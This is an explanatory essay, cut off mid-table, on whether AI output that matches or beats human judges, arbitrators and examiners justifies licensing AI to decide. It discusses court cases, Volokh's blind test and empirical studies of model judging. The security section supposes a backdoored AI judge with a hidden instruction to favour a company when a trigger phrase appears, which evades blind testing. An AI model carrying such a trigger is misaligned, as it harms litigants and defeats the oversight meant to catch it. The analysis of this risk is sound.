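# Is output that matches a human's enough to license AI as a judge, teacher or examiner?

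## Authority roles and what it means for AI output to match a human's

Judges, arbitrators, examiners and teachers make decisions that other people have to accept, such as who owes money, who goes to prison and who passes a course. AI systems can now write judgments, mark essays and give lessons, and people may find it hard to tell the results from human work. People disagree about whether institutions should let an AI make such decisions itself. Some hold that an AI should have the job if it decides as well as a human, or if nobody can tell its decisions from a human's. Others hold that a position of authority requires more than good output, for instance a right to decide for others, or somebody who answers for wrong decisions.

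In June 2025 a judge in the Argentine province of Chubut convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two years and six months in prison. The defence appealed, mainly objecting to security camera footage from near the scene and an expert's comparison of that footage with the defendant and his car. In the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), three appeal judges reported that the trial judge's reasons contained a chatbot's leftover message that point IV was now re-edited, free of citations and ready to copy and paste. It appeared just above the section rejecting these objections. The appeal judges raised the use of AI on their own initiative, annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial. They did not know what the judge had asked the tool to do, so they could not trace the judge's reasoning, and they thought it likely that the judge had handed over the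 decision. They also conceded that they would never have noticed without the leftover message.

In March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the appeal panel. *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* holds that an appeal court reviews a judge's written reasons and may not examine the judge's private deliberation or the materials that went into it. Annulment requires a concrete harm to a party or a substantial breach of a constitutional guarantee, and doubt about how the judge drafted the text meets neither condition. The judge who signs the text is responsible for all of it. The court sent the case to a new panel to hear the objections that the first panel had not reached.

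It remains unclear how much the chatbot did. "Re-edited" could describe a judge who wrote a draft and had a tool polish it about as well as a judge who asked for a ruling. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* opens with a hypothetical case without this ambiguity: lawyers everywhere praise a court's opinion as well reasoned and fair, then learn that an AI wrote it. Suppose the losing party learns this too. It cannot point to a bad argument or an overlooked document, so what, if anything, can it still complain about?

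A decision can be challenged because the wrong person made it. That challenge succeeded in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), where a care provider had lost an arbitration over about 1.2 million Canadian dollars because the arbitrator found its claim too late. Quebec courts may not review whether an arbitrator got the law right, so even a "legally tenuous" award stands. But the parties had chosen this arbitrator and were entitled to his decision. The court relied on the maxim "he who decides must hear", meaning that a party has had a hearing only if the person who decides gave it. It set the award aside because the arbitrator had delegated his authority to an AI tool. The evidence of delegation was that every article and precedent he relied on was fictitious, so the court was not dealing with a flawless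 judgment. It expressly left open whether an error-free decision might survive on an ordinary appeal, where correctness does count.

Most losing parties would never ask whether the judge used AI. Quebec's guidelines for judges contain no duty to disclose it, as the Canadian lawyer Lee points out in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026), and the only reliable sign is a citation that does not check out. Better tools will produce fewer such citations.

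### Expertise and office

An authority role is a position whose holder may make decisions that bind others on behalf of an institution. These decisions take effect because of the holder's position, and even a mistaken one stands until someone with the power to set it aside does so. This is why the loser of a badly reasoned arbitration in Quebec usually still has to pay. People take an expert's advice, by contrast, because it is likely to be right, and they can drop it when they find better advice.

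A judge's order in a contract dispute changes people's obligations, while a law professor's analysis does not, even if the professor understands the dispute better than the judge. Similarly, a private tutor and an examiner may both give the same essay a B. The tutor's B is information for the student, while the examiner's B goes on a certificate that universities and employers act on.

Some of a teacher's work requires expertise, and some requires the authority of the office. Explaining fractions takes expertise, and a pupil who learns them better from a book or a chatbot can use that instead. Awarding a mark that counts, or deciding that a pupil must repeat a year, takes authority. An AI could therefore take over much of a teacher's work before any question of authority arose. The question arises much sooner for a judge, because nearly everything a judge does leads up to an order.

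Skill matters in authority roles too, but people disagree about whether an AI that has shown the skill should be given the role for that reason alone.

### From assistant to decider

AI enters authority roles gradually. As an assistant, it searches, summarises, transcribes, translates, or corrects text the office-holder has written. The blogger Althouse (2026) quotes a Washington Post interview with Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, whose AI tool instantly produces the kind of chronology that used to take law clerks up to an hour. The newspaper also cited a study in which over 60 percent of the judges surveyed had used AI in their work. Althouse remarks that this counts only the judges who admitted it.

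As a drafter, the AI writes all or part of a decision for a human to adopt. The human may have already settled the outcome and want only the reasons written up, or the AI may propose the outcome too. When the AI proposes a decision and a human formally adopts it, the arrangement is called human sign-off. As a decider, the AI issues a decision that takes effect without a human adopting it. The legal scholar Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, calls this move from drafting to deciding the "AI Promotion".

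A license is official permission for an AI to make the binding decision itself. An AI that only researches and drafts has no license, no matter how heavily the human relies on it. An AI can still be licensed if its decisions can be appealed to a human, because trial judges also make binding decisions that can be appealed.

Official rules for judges tend not to license AI to judge, though they differ in how much help they let it give. Quebec's four chief judges declare in *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, 2026) that generative AI cannot do any part of the work of judging. According to Lee, their guidelines let judges use it to correct or translate their own text but not to weigh evidence or draft reasons. Chubut's rules allow AI to help with drafts if a human reviews them and makes the final decision. The chief justice of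 the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, wants AI to be "an aid to, not a replacement of" judicial decision-making, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria*. French law allows only natural persons to be arbitrators, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). A large American arbitration body now offers an AI arbitrator, but a human must review its work.

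An outsider may not be able to tell what role a tool played. The Quebec court inferred from the fictitious authorities that the arbitrator had given up his role. The arbitrator says, in an account Mayer Brown relays from *Global Arbitration Review*, that he wrote the award himself and afterwards asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, which he did not check. If he is right, the tool was an unreliable assistant, but if the court is right, it did at least part of the deciding without a license.

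### Four ways to match a human

Alan Turing proposed assessing a machine by its output in 1950, when he devised the imitation game as an indirect way to address whether machines can think. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an interrogator holds a text conversation with two witnesses, one human and one machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot accurately tell which is which. The interrogator's freedom to choose the questions matters. In the paper, people who only read transcripts of similar tests were right about 49% of the time, against 65% for the original interrogators, although the two groups came from different populations. Like those readers, a litigant who receives a judgment or a student who receives a marked essay mostly has to assess the output without being able to question whoever produced it.

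Turing's game tests for one kind of match, but someone who claims that an AI matches a human judge or examiner may mean any of four things.

| Kind of match | What has to be true | What a test of it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Output indistinguishability | Competent evaluators who do not know the source cannot tell the AI's decisions or texts from those of human office-holders | Unlabelled samples of both |
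| Output parity | Evaluators rate the AI's output at least as good as a human's, whether or not they can tell the two apart | Ratings, and some agreement on what counts as good |
| Same results | The AI reaches the outcomes that human office-holders reach in the same cases | Cases that both have decided |
| Same error rate | The AI gets cases wrong as often as humans do | A standard of correctness independent of both |

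An AI can easily satisfy one of these without satisfying another. If a human examiner marks 100 scripts pass or fail and gets 10 wrong, and an AI gets a different 10 wrong, their error rates are the same but they disagree about 20 candidates. An AI that copied the examiner on every script would repeat all 10 mistakes. An AI's written comments can also have output parity with the examiner's without being indistinguishable from them, for example if teachers find the AI's comments more helpful but anyone can spot them because each is exactly four sentences long.

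AI output that is indistinguishable from a human's can also hide errors. The Quebec court noted that invented citations often have all the features of real ones and that only careful checking exposes them. A reader who does not check will mistake a judgment that relies on them for an ordinary one.

Studies of AI judging have compared model and human results in more than one way. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent, and precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. This design compares which factors influence the model and the judges, which a count of agreements would miss. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, asked four models to forecast every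 argued merits case of the US Supreme Court's October 2025 term. The models were surprisingly accurate about some aspects, but the usual measures overstated their performance. Forecasting is also an odd form of matching, because a model can predict a ruling that it would not have reached itself.

Much less is known about error rates. Daniel Ho, a professor at Stanford Law School, complains in the school's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* that "we know surprisingly little" about how legal AI systems perform and how likely they are to err. The same article counts over 1,700 legal cases involving hallucinated facts, cases or law. To calculate an error rate, we would also need the number of cases in which AI made no such mistake.

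Shortly before Volokh's essay appeared, Axios called AI "woefully unprepared" for judging. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture by Eric Posner, reports that by 2026 AI systems write polished, coherent opinions that readers can struggle to tell from human ones. The appeal judges in Chubut acknowledged this difficulty with a section of a real criminal judgment. Stronger models have since replaced those in the two studies above, so those studies' results are better read as a lower bound on what AI can do at the end of 2026. AI can now plausibly produce finished legal text that readers cannot tell from a human's, at least if they do not check the sources. It is much harder to say whether AI judges would err less often than human ones.

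### Legitimacy, accountability and procedural justice

Posner grants that AI opinions can pass for human ones, but in a close case he still wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A coin flip is no more accurate when a human does it, so Posner must want the human for some reason other than a better result, and there are several possible reasons.

Legitimacy could mean normative legitimacy, which is actually having the right to decide for others. A passer-by who announces a wise sentence in a courtroom does not have that right. A decider has perceived legitimacy when the people affected think it has that right, so a corrupt court can have perceived legitimacy for years and an honest court can lose it. Surveys that measure perceived legitimacy therefore cannot establish normative legitimacy.

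Accountability is an office-holder's duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them, correct them and impose consequences. Lee quotes Quebec's guidelines, which describe generative AI as "not subject to any form of accountability" and bar judges from blaming an error on the tool.

Procedural justice is the fairness of the process that leads to a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. The maxim that whoever decides a case must hear it is a procedural rule, and someone who deserved to lose can still complain that a court broke it. How fair a procedure seems may also depend on who is deciding. The human–AI fairness gap is the difference between people's fairness ratings of the same procedure when a human decides and when an AI decides.

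The losing party in the imaginary case could accept every line of the AI's judgment and still object that the AI had no right to decide, that nobody is accountable for the decision, or that no one listened to them before deciding. Defenders of the output argument think these objections fail once the output is good enough. They argue from four premises that output parity or output indistinguishability is enough for a license.

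## The argument that good output is enough

The output argument applies to any authority role, although its best-known defender wrote about judges. It runs as follows.

1. The point of the role is to produce good decisions.
2. Blind evaluation of output, in which the evaluators do not know who produced what, measures how good the decisions are.
3. Under blind evaluation, the AI does at least as well as the average office-holder.
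4. Nothing apart from output bears on fitness for the role.

Therefore, the institution should license the AI.

Premise 3 is a factual claim about a particular AI, and a test could disprove it. Premises 1 and 4 are claims about what matters, and a person can accept one without the other. Someone may think courts exist to decide cases well and still want a judge whom the public can remove from office. Without premise 4, the argument shows only that the AI is good at judging, which may also be true of a law professor who has no authority to decide cases.

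Volokh makes the argument most fully in *Chief Justice Robots*, which he wrote as a thought experiment. Axios quotes him asking, in a lecture, why anyone should prefer judges "who are proven to produce a worse work product".

### Volokh's test

A program that reliably gives patients correct diagnoses is good enough for the job, whether or not anybody calls it intelligent. Volokh thinks the same of judging. He values a judge's oath, sense of honour and good character as means to fair and sound results, so he thinks an AI that gets those results without them lacks nothing that matters. He gives the same answer to the objections that a machine cannot truly follow rules and cannot feel compassion. If people want compassionate judgments, they can ask the evaluators which judgments are the most compassionate. Premise 1 is therefore broader than it looks, because a "good" decision can be merciful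 as well as legally correct, as long as evaluators can recognise mercy in a written decision.

Volokh calls his test the Modified John Henry Test. John Henry, a railway worker in an American folk song, raced a steam drill, won, and died of the effort. Volokh considers the race pointless, since the railway could never have hired a team of John Henrys. It only needed to know whether the drill beat the average worker. An AI judge likewise has to match the average of the people it would replace. That average depends on the post. An AI candidate for the US Supreme Court would compete with respected appeal judges, while one for a local trial court would compete with ordinary trial judges.

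Suppose a court system runs the test with the numbers Volokh suggests. Ten of its judges and one AI each write an opinion in the same ten cases, which makes 110 opinions. Ten retired judges read all the opinions without names and vote for each one that persuades them its result is right, so each contestant can get up to 100 votes. The human judges get 48, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 75, an average of 61, and the AI gets 63. The AI passes because it beats their average, even though four of the ten judges did better. A litigant who drew the AI instead of a random judge would get a slightly more persuasive opinion on average. Volokh leaves the passing rule open, and a cautious court could require a bigger margin, since a lead of two votes might be luck.

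### Persuasion in place of correctness

The retired judges vote on whether an opinion persuaded them because, in Volokh's view, there is no agreed list of correct answers to check it against. Lawyers disagree about what is correct, and one lawyer may find several answers to the same question defensible. But every reader can say whether an opinion convinced them that its result is correct. Lawyers often praise a clever argument that they reject, but Volokh doesn't count this as being persuaded. A reader who votes for an opinion believes its result is correct, so it would be odd for them to add that its author is bad at judging.

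Volokh also uses the persuasion standard to design an AI judge. The AI writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, estimates how persuasive each one is, and issues the one it rates highest. An AI that can write winning briefs for lawyers can already do most of this. Volokh expects this step from brief-writer to judge to be his most controversial claim.

An opinion can persuade a panel and still be wrong. Suppose a landlord and a tenant dispute a lease, and a binding precedent settles the matter for the tenant, but neither side cites it and the AI misses it. The AI rules for the landlord because its best opinion for that side persuades seven of the ten retired judges, while its best opinion for the tenant would persuade only three. Then somebody shows the panel the precedent, and all ten agree that the tenant should have won. The seven can admit their mistake without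 a theory of legal truth, because they are applying their own standards with more information.

Volokh accepts a version of this point for opinions that make new law. A judge who makes a new rule has to predict whether it will do more good than harm and whether later courts will struggle to apply it. Evaluators are not good at such predictions either, so an AI might win only because they share its errors. He still considers the test the best measure available, "whether or not it's a great measure".

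His general reply is that fallible people also choose human judges. Presidents, senators and voters have hidden biases and fall for bad arguments, but "we have to choose judges somehow". This is a good answer to anyone who rejects AI judges merely because a panel might be mistaken.

This answer is weaker if the panel's mistakes favour the AI. Volokh's AI chooses a result because it can be written up persuasively, while a human judge usually chooses one for other reasons and then tries to write it up persuasively. When the persuasive answer is wrong, the AI will always choose it, but a human judge will do so only some of the time. The AI could therefore match the human judges' score while making more mistakes than they do. Volokh trusts retired judges to see through manipulation after decades of listening to lawyers. They may well do so, but the test depends on this skill without measuring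 it.

On questions of fact, Volokh would judge the AI by accuracy rather than persuasion, because whether a witness is lying has a true answer, whatever a panel thinks. He would give the AI and several experienced judges recordings of testimony, documents and summaries of forensic evidence from cases where the organisers know what happened, for example because conclusive proof turned up later. The AI passes if it finds the truth at least as often as the judges do. Volokh grants that most real disputes never get such a clear answer, but he sees no reason why an AI that matches the judges in the clear cases should do worse than them in the others.

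In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) wants accuracy to be the standard for law too. His model is baseball, where human umpires miscall about 8 percent of balls and strikes and even opponents of robot umpires concede that the machines are more accurate. For courts, he suggests checking whether an AI predicts appeal judges' rulings better than lower-court judges do. He also suggests an AI that decides as the majority of qualified judges would. This second proposal relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, which implies that if judges are each right more often than not and err independently, their majority is right more often than any one of them. If three such judges are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right about 78 percent of the time.

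Hasday's proposals avoid rewarding eloquence, but they still depend on human judges. Appeal judges can be wrong, and nobody can confirm that judges are right more than half the time without already knowing the right answers.

### From staff attorney to judge

Volokh works up to AI judges in steps, starting with court interpreters, then programs that write briefs for lawyers, then an AI staff attorney. A staff attorney is a lawyer who drafts opinions for a court. At first the AI writes up a result that the judge has chosen, and later it proposes the result as well. Volokh asks why it shouldn't decide cases itself if judges almost never need to change its drafts and it also passes the test.

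Law firms do something similar with junior lawyers. The partners check every brief an associate writes until they conclude that the associate's work is good enough in general, then make the associate a partner and stop checking. Volokh calls this a switch from retail to wholesale evaluation.

The comparison with law firms supports premise 3 more than premise 4. Excellent briefs give the existing partners a reason to promote an associate, but only the partners can give the associate a partner's authority. If they refuse, the associate remains an associate with the same skills.

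In 2024 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky tried Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as a judge, giving it the briefs in every case the US Supreme Court had decided on the merits so far that term. He concluded that Claude "consistently decides cases correctly" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?*, 2024). He later had a newer version analyse a difficult question about the right to confront witnesses, and Justice Elena Kagan said it had done "an exceptional job", according to the legal news site Above the Law.

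In 2025 Unikowsky had Claude answer the justices' real questions from a case he had argued himself, and declared that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. Lawfare's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) notes that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that in March 2026 Justice Samuel Alito asked Unikowsky in open court whether the justices should have Claude decide the case he was arguing. These trials impressed experts but did not meet Volokh's test, which requires that the AI compete against humans and that evaluators not know which work is the AI's. The experts knew they were reading an AI, and no human judges competed against it.

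Peer review, in which outside experts advise a journal's editor on an article before publication, offers a trial much closer to his design. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors who did not know the source preferred the AI review in the large majority of cases. The AI beat some of the best performers in the field, although Volokh would have required it only to match the average.

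Even so, a reviewer only advises the editor, who makes the decision. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI reviews can improve papers but holds that an accountable editor must still decide what to publish. He can agree with every result in King and Worthington's experiments and still oppose giving AI that role, because he rejects premise 4.

### Cheaper, faster and less prejudiced

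Supporters of AI judges expect them to cost less, work faster, serve people who cannot afford the present system, and treat the parties more equally. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato made most of these points in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977), four decades before Volokh. He assumed for the sake of argument that scholars had found a way to determine the right legal answer in every case. A lawyer would type in the facts, and the computer would compare them with the facts of all earlier cases and return a score. A score near 1 would mean that the law strongly favoured the plaintiff, a score near 0 that the case was close, and a negative score that the defendant won.

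D'Amato proposed to start with procedure, jurisdiction and the question of which state's law applies, since parties spend fortunes on these before a court considers the dispute itself. Human judges could review any result between −0.05 and 0.05. He thought most people would rather have a cheap and prompt answer to such questions than a right one. He acknowledged that the law would stop developing in these areas, because the computer's decisions would only reflect old ones. Legislatures would have to make any changes. Unlike Volokh, he proposed no blind test, since he assumed that correct answers existed and that the computer would find them.

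D'Amato drew his argument about access from psychotherapy. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program that imitated a therapist and was appalled when psychiatrists wanted to use such programs on patients. D'Amato answered that most people could not afford a therapist, so their choice was between a computer and nothing. Volokh similarly argues that a mediocre AI lawyer may be better than no lawyer.

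Pressure on courts makes this kind of argument more attractive. In *Beyond chatbots*, Schwartz (2026), a California judge, writes that AI is increasing the demands on already overburdened courts, and wants the state's judiciary to evaluate openly how AI might assist judges. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026) thinks this pressure will probably make AI drafting irresistible to courts.

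However, the comparison with therapy only partly applies to judges, as D'Amato noticed. Parties do not pay the judge, and small-claims courts keep their fees low. Poor litigants mostly lack the money for a lawyer, and an AI lawyer would help them without an AI judge. An AI judge could still improve access by shortening the queue and, as Volokh expects, by reading the documents and witness statements itself, which would make lawyers less necessary.

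A mediocre lawyer may be better than none, since a lawyer's mistakes mainly hurt the client who hired them. The same reasoning doesn't support a mediocre judge, because a judge's order also binds the other side, who may have been better off with no decision. If an AI judge wrongly evicts a tenant within a day, the tenant gains nothing from the speed, even if a human judge would have taken a year. The need for access to justice is therefore a good reason to prefer a cheaper judge of equal quality, but a poor reason to accept a worse one.

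Courts could also get much of the saving without licensing anything. Volokh acknowledges that a judge with an AI staff attorney would decide cases far more quickly, and that this may be enough. But he thinks the human judge would bring prejudice, such as a soft spot for a friend's client or a good-looking witness, or a wish to please voters. He calls freedom from human prejudice the main advantage of an AI judge over a human judge with AI help. The benefits make a strong case for AI assistance, but the case for a license depends on whether an AI judge would be less biased than the judge who would otherwise check its drafts.

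Volokh accepts that AI can be biased. An AI that learned from a court's past convictions could learn the court's racism too. But he argues that an AI's bias is easier to find than a human judge's. Testers can give the AI the same case twice, first with a white defendant and then with a black one, and make it forget the first case in between. Nobody can do this reliably with a human judge. The method works best for biases that testers think of looking for, and Volokh concedes that subtler ones may go undetected.

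Some writers consider reluctance to use AI judges a prejudice. Woods (2022) argues in *Robophobia* that people worry constantly about machines' bias against humans but hardly ever about their own bias against machines, which does harm when it makes them reject the better decision-maker. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, extends the case for AI judges to career and academic evaluation and maintains that humans are far more biased than AI, though he cites no comparison. But he thinks being judged by a machine still feels wrong because people notice countless small differences between cases that they cannot put into words.

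Volokh argues that if this sensitivity leads to better decisions, the panel will prefer the human opinions and the AI will fail. This argument holds only when the sensitivity shows in the written opinion, because the panel cannot see what a judge noticed about a witness but left out.

### The conditions Volokh adds

Volokh would require an AI judge not only to pass his test but also to give written reasons, be secure against manipulation, prove itself in arbitration first and have constitutional authorisation. Has he then admitted that output is not enough?

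Requiring AI judges to give written reasons is consistent with the output argument, because the reasons are part of the output. Volokh wants AI judges to explain their decisions more fully than human judges, who often rule on a motion in one line. He says people may trust a human judge's character, but they can base their trust in an AI only on its written justifications.

Security is harder to reconcile with premise 4. Two AI judges could write identical opinions in every test case even if one contained a hidden instruction to favour a certain company whenever a particular phrase appeared, as long as the phrase did not come up in the test. Only one of them would be fit to judge, and no one could tell which from their test output. A defender of premise 4 can answer that "output" includes every decision the AI will ever make, and that security matters because it affects those decisions. This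 answer saves premise 4 but undermines premise 2, because a blind evaluation of ten cases does not measure all future decisions.

Volokh points out that human judges can be bribed or threatened too. But a single program might decide most of the cases in a jurisdiction, so an attacker could gain far more by hacking it than by bribing one judge. He suggests publishing the code to expose hidden instructions, but warns that litigants with access to the program could try thousands of versions of a claim until they found wording that won. Several separately designed programs could also vote on each case.

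Volokh likes arbitration as a trial run because businesses can agree to an AI arbitrator by contract long before the public would force one on criminal defendants. Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) already promote an AI arbitrator, Arbitrus.ai, in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*. McLaren is the chief technology officer of Fortuna Arbitration, the firm behind the product, so they have a financial interest in the argument.

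Using a trial run to collect evidence is consistent with premise 4. But businesses that sign such a contract have also agreed to be bound, unlike a criminal defendant. If output were all that mattered, this difference would be relevant only to how easily the trial run could be arranged. Volokh treats the difference as a fact about what the public will tolerate, and does not say whether the defendant would have a fair complaint.

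Volokh reads the US Constitution as requiring human judges, so even a flawless AI could not be an ordinary federal judge without an amendment. He thinks so large a change should have the support of much more than a bare majority. He can still say that the public should decide how to vote on the amendment by looking at the AI's output, though only the amendment would give the AI its authority. This is consistent with the output argument, which is that the institution *should* license the AI, not that the AI already has a license.

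This defence holds only if the public has no good reason to refuse an AI whose output is good enough, and Volokh accepts that the public may have one. If people do not regard a kind of judging as legitimate, he writes, "that may be reason enough to reject such judging", even if their views are irrational. He predicts that cheaper and faster justice would persuade them to accept AI judges, but until then a lack of perceived legitimacy could keep out an AI that had passed every test.

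He makes another exception for the most divisive constitutional questions, such as abortion and gun rights. People may want other people to decide these however good the AI's decisions are, so he would let an all-human council review them. The AI chief justice would keep about 90 percent of the job. Volokh therefore does not fully accept premise 4. He holds that good output is enough for most legal questions, provided that the AI is secure and the public authorises it. That position is more plausible than the bare output argument, but he needs to explain why citizens may insist on a human for a ruling on abortion, regardless of quality, while a defendant facing ten years in prison may not.

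## What tests of output can and cannot show

Even if only output matters, someone still has to measure it. Premise 2 is that blind evaluation can do this, and premise 3 is that an AI evaluated this way does at least as well as the average office-holder. In the most informative tests so far, researchers gave judges and language models the same case, varied a few details, and recorded which details changed the decision. These were not blind contests like Volokh's Modified John Henry Test.

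### The war-crimes appeal

In 2011 an international tribunal convicted Momčilo Perišić, the former top officer of the Yugoslav army, of aiding war crimes by supporting Serb forces in Bosnia. Its appeal judges reversed the conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support at the crimes. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn based an experiment with 31 US federal judges on this case. Each judge had an hour to read the facts, the briefs, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal ruling, and decide whether to uphold or reverse a fictional defendant's conviction.

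Spamann and Klöhn created four versions of the case by varying the earlier ruling and the defendant. The ruling either made specific direction unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, or required it, which favoured reversal. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who later helped lead a reconciliation commission or a Serb who had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The ruling was legally relevant, though not strictly binding, but the defendant's conduct after the war was legally irrelevant. The researchers later gave the same case to 91 law students.

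In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each version of the case 25 times. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model, so it worked from summaries it had written. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
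| Sympathetic | Reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges were harder on the unsympathetic defendant, and precedent had no statistically significant effect on them in the expected direction. GPT-4o, by contrast, was 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the decision when precedent favored reversal, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The students' decisions resembled GPT-4o's.

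The results support a weaker claim than Posner's summary, reported by the University of Chicago Law School, that the AI "simply followed the law". When precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o still upheld about three convictions in four, and it did not differ significantly from the judges. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding, perhaps because appeal courts usually uphold. Most of the gap between the model and the judges comes from the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent against him. Only about eight judges on average saw each version, so a few different votes would have changed the results.

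None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a blind panel would have found ordinary legal arguments and missed sympathy's apparent influence on the result. This is a problem for premise 2, although here missing that influence would have favoured the humans. Three of the 31 judges also wrote reasons that supported the opposite of the result they chose. GPT-4o never did this, but the judges, unlike the model, were working under time pressure.

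Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with other models and settings, and 12 of the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro was the furthest from the judges, with an average difference of about 60 percentage points. GPT-4.1 was closer to the judges than to the students, but it followed precedent at one randomness setting and tended to go against it at another.

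They also tried to get GPT-4o to decide more like a judge:

- When they asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, the model answered 17 or 18 in every version.
- When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it often mentioned the defendant's good conduct only to dismiss it. It also stopped responding to precedent.
- They gave it Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), in which five fictional judges with different philosophies rule on trapped cavers who ate a companion. The model predicted that two of them would uphold the war-crimes conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when it had to adopt each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time.
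- When it played a legal scholar reviewing the trial court, the defendant's character finally made a measurable difference. As the paper words the result, however, the model was harsher on the sympathetic defendant, which is the reverse of what the judges did.

The model could describe judges who depart from precedent, but the researchers could not get it to decide as one.

### Closer to the law, further from the judges

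Legal scholars call judges formalists if they apply the rules whatever the result, and realists if morality, policy or the people involved also influence them. GPT-4o was more formalist than the judges. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested newer models on a more ordinary case, taken from an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann, and found a much larger difference.

In a hypothetical case from Klerman and Spamann's experiment, a woman is badly hurt in a car accident while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies. Wyoming courts follow the rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. South Dakota courts use a looser standard, the law of the state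 with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic.

Of 61 federal judges, 52 percent chose the legally correct state, about the rate expected by chance. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. GPT-4o was correct 90 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50 percent. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or on any model.

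If the correct answer is the measure, the best models beat the judges easily. But were the judges really wrong half the time?

Some of the judges' rulings were clearly errors. In one South Dakota version, 17 judges chose the wrong state, 9 of them after concluding that the two people lived in different states. The driver had moved since the accident, but what matters legally is where people lived when it happened. Other judges may have used the discretion the standard gave them. One pointed out that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, and thought the shared home in Nebraska trivial by comparison. Posner and Saran are not sure that such a ruling is an error.

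The judges may also have found the cap unjust. Only 31 percent of them applied it, though 46 percent should have under the law, and two judges in the Wyoming versions openly appealed to public policy to avoid it. The sample is too small to prove a general aversion to the cap. The judges also had only 50 minutes, with no clerks or colleagues to consult.

An AI can differ from human judges because it is better at law or because it lacks something that makes them good judges, and its score cannot show which. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran infer that GPT-4o was the worse judge, because it decided cases as students did and few people think students judge better than professionals. That inference is hasty, because students might be better than judges at applying a precedent in a written exercise and much worse at the rest of the job.

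Even baseball, Hasday's example of accuracy that everyone accepts, has this problem. When a pitch barely clips the edge of the strike zone, human umpires usually call it a ball. The rule book arguably makes it a strike, but players and fans expect a ball. Whether the umpire is wrong depends on whether the rule book or that expectation sets the standard.

Bail decisions seem easier to check because we can observe whether a released defendant returns to court. Posner and Saran discuss a study in New York, where judges were legally required to consider only the risk of flight. A statistical model predicted this risk better than the judges did, and using it could have cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. But many of the judges were also considering public safety and the seriousness of the charge. A formalist will see this as disobeying the law, though a realist may think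 the judges were right to do it.

Before testing an AI judge, a court must therefore choose what to test for. GPT-5 would score badly on agreement with the 61 judges but perfectly on following the law as Klerman and Spamann defined it. Premise 3 can therefore be true of the same AI by one measure and false by the other.

### How much a better advocate helps

In these experiments the researchers wrote the briefs for both sides, but in real disputes one side often has the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much difference this makes to an AI judge.

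The study used 15 appeals on which the original judges disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. Twenty set-ups, using the same models or others, then acted as judges in 24,000 trials. In each trial, the judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

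The advocates were assigned sides at random, so each got the stronger side of a case about as often as the weaker one. If the quality of the advocacy made no difference, each would win about half the time. But the better advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge.

For each judge, the table gives the better advocate's win rate in the most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, and how often the judge changed its decision when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. The first figure in each cell is for the version that reasons more before answering.

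| AI judge | Better advocate won | Decision changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the order test) | 67% / 66% | 11% / 11% |
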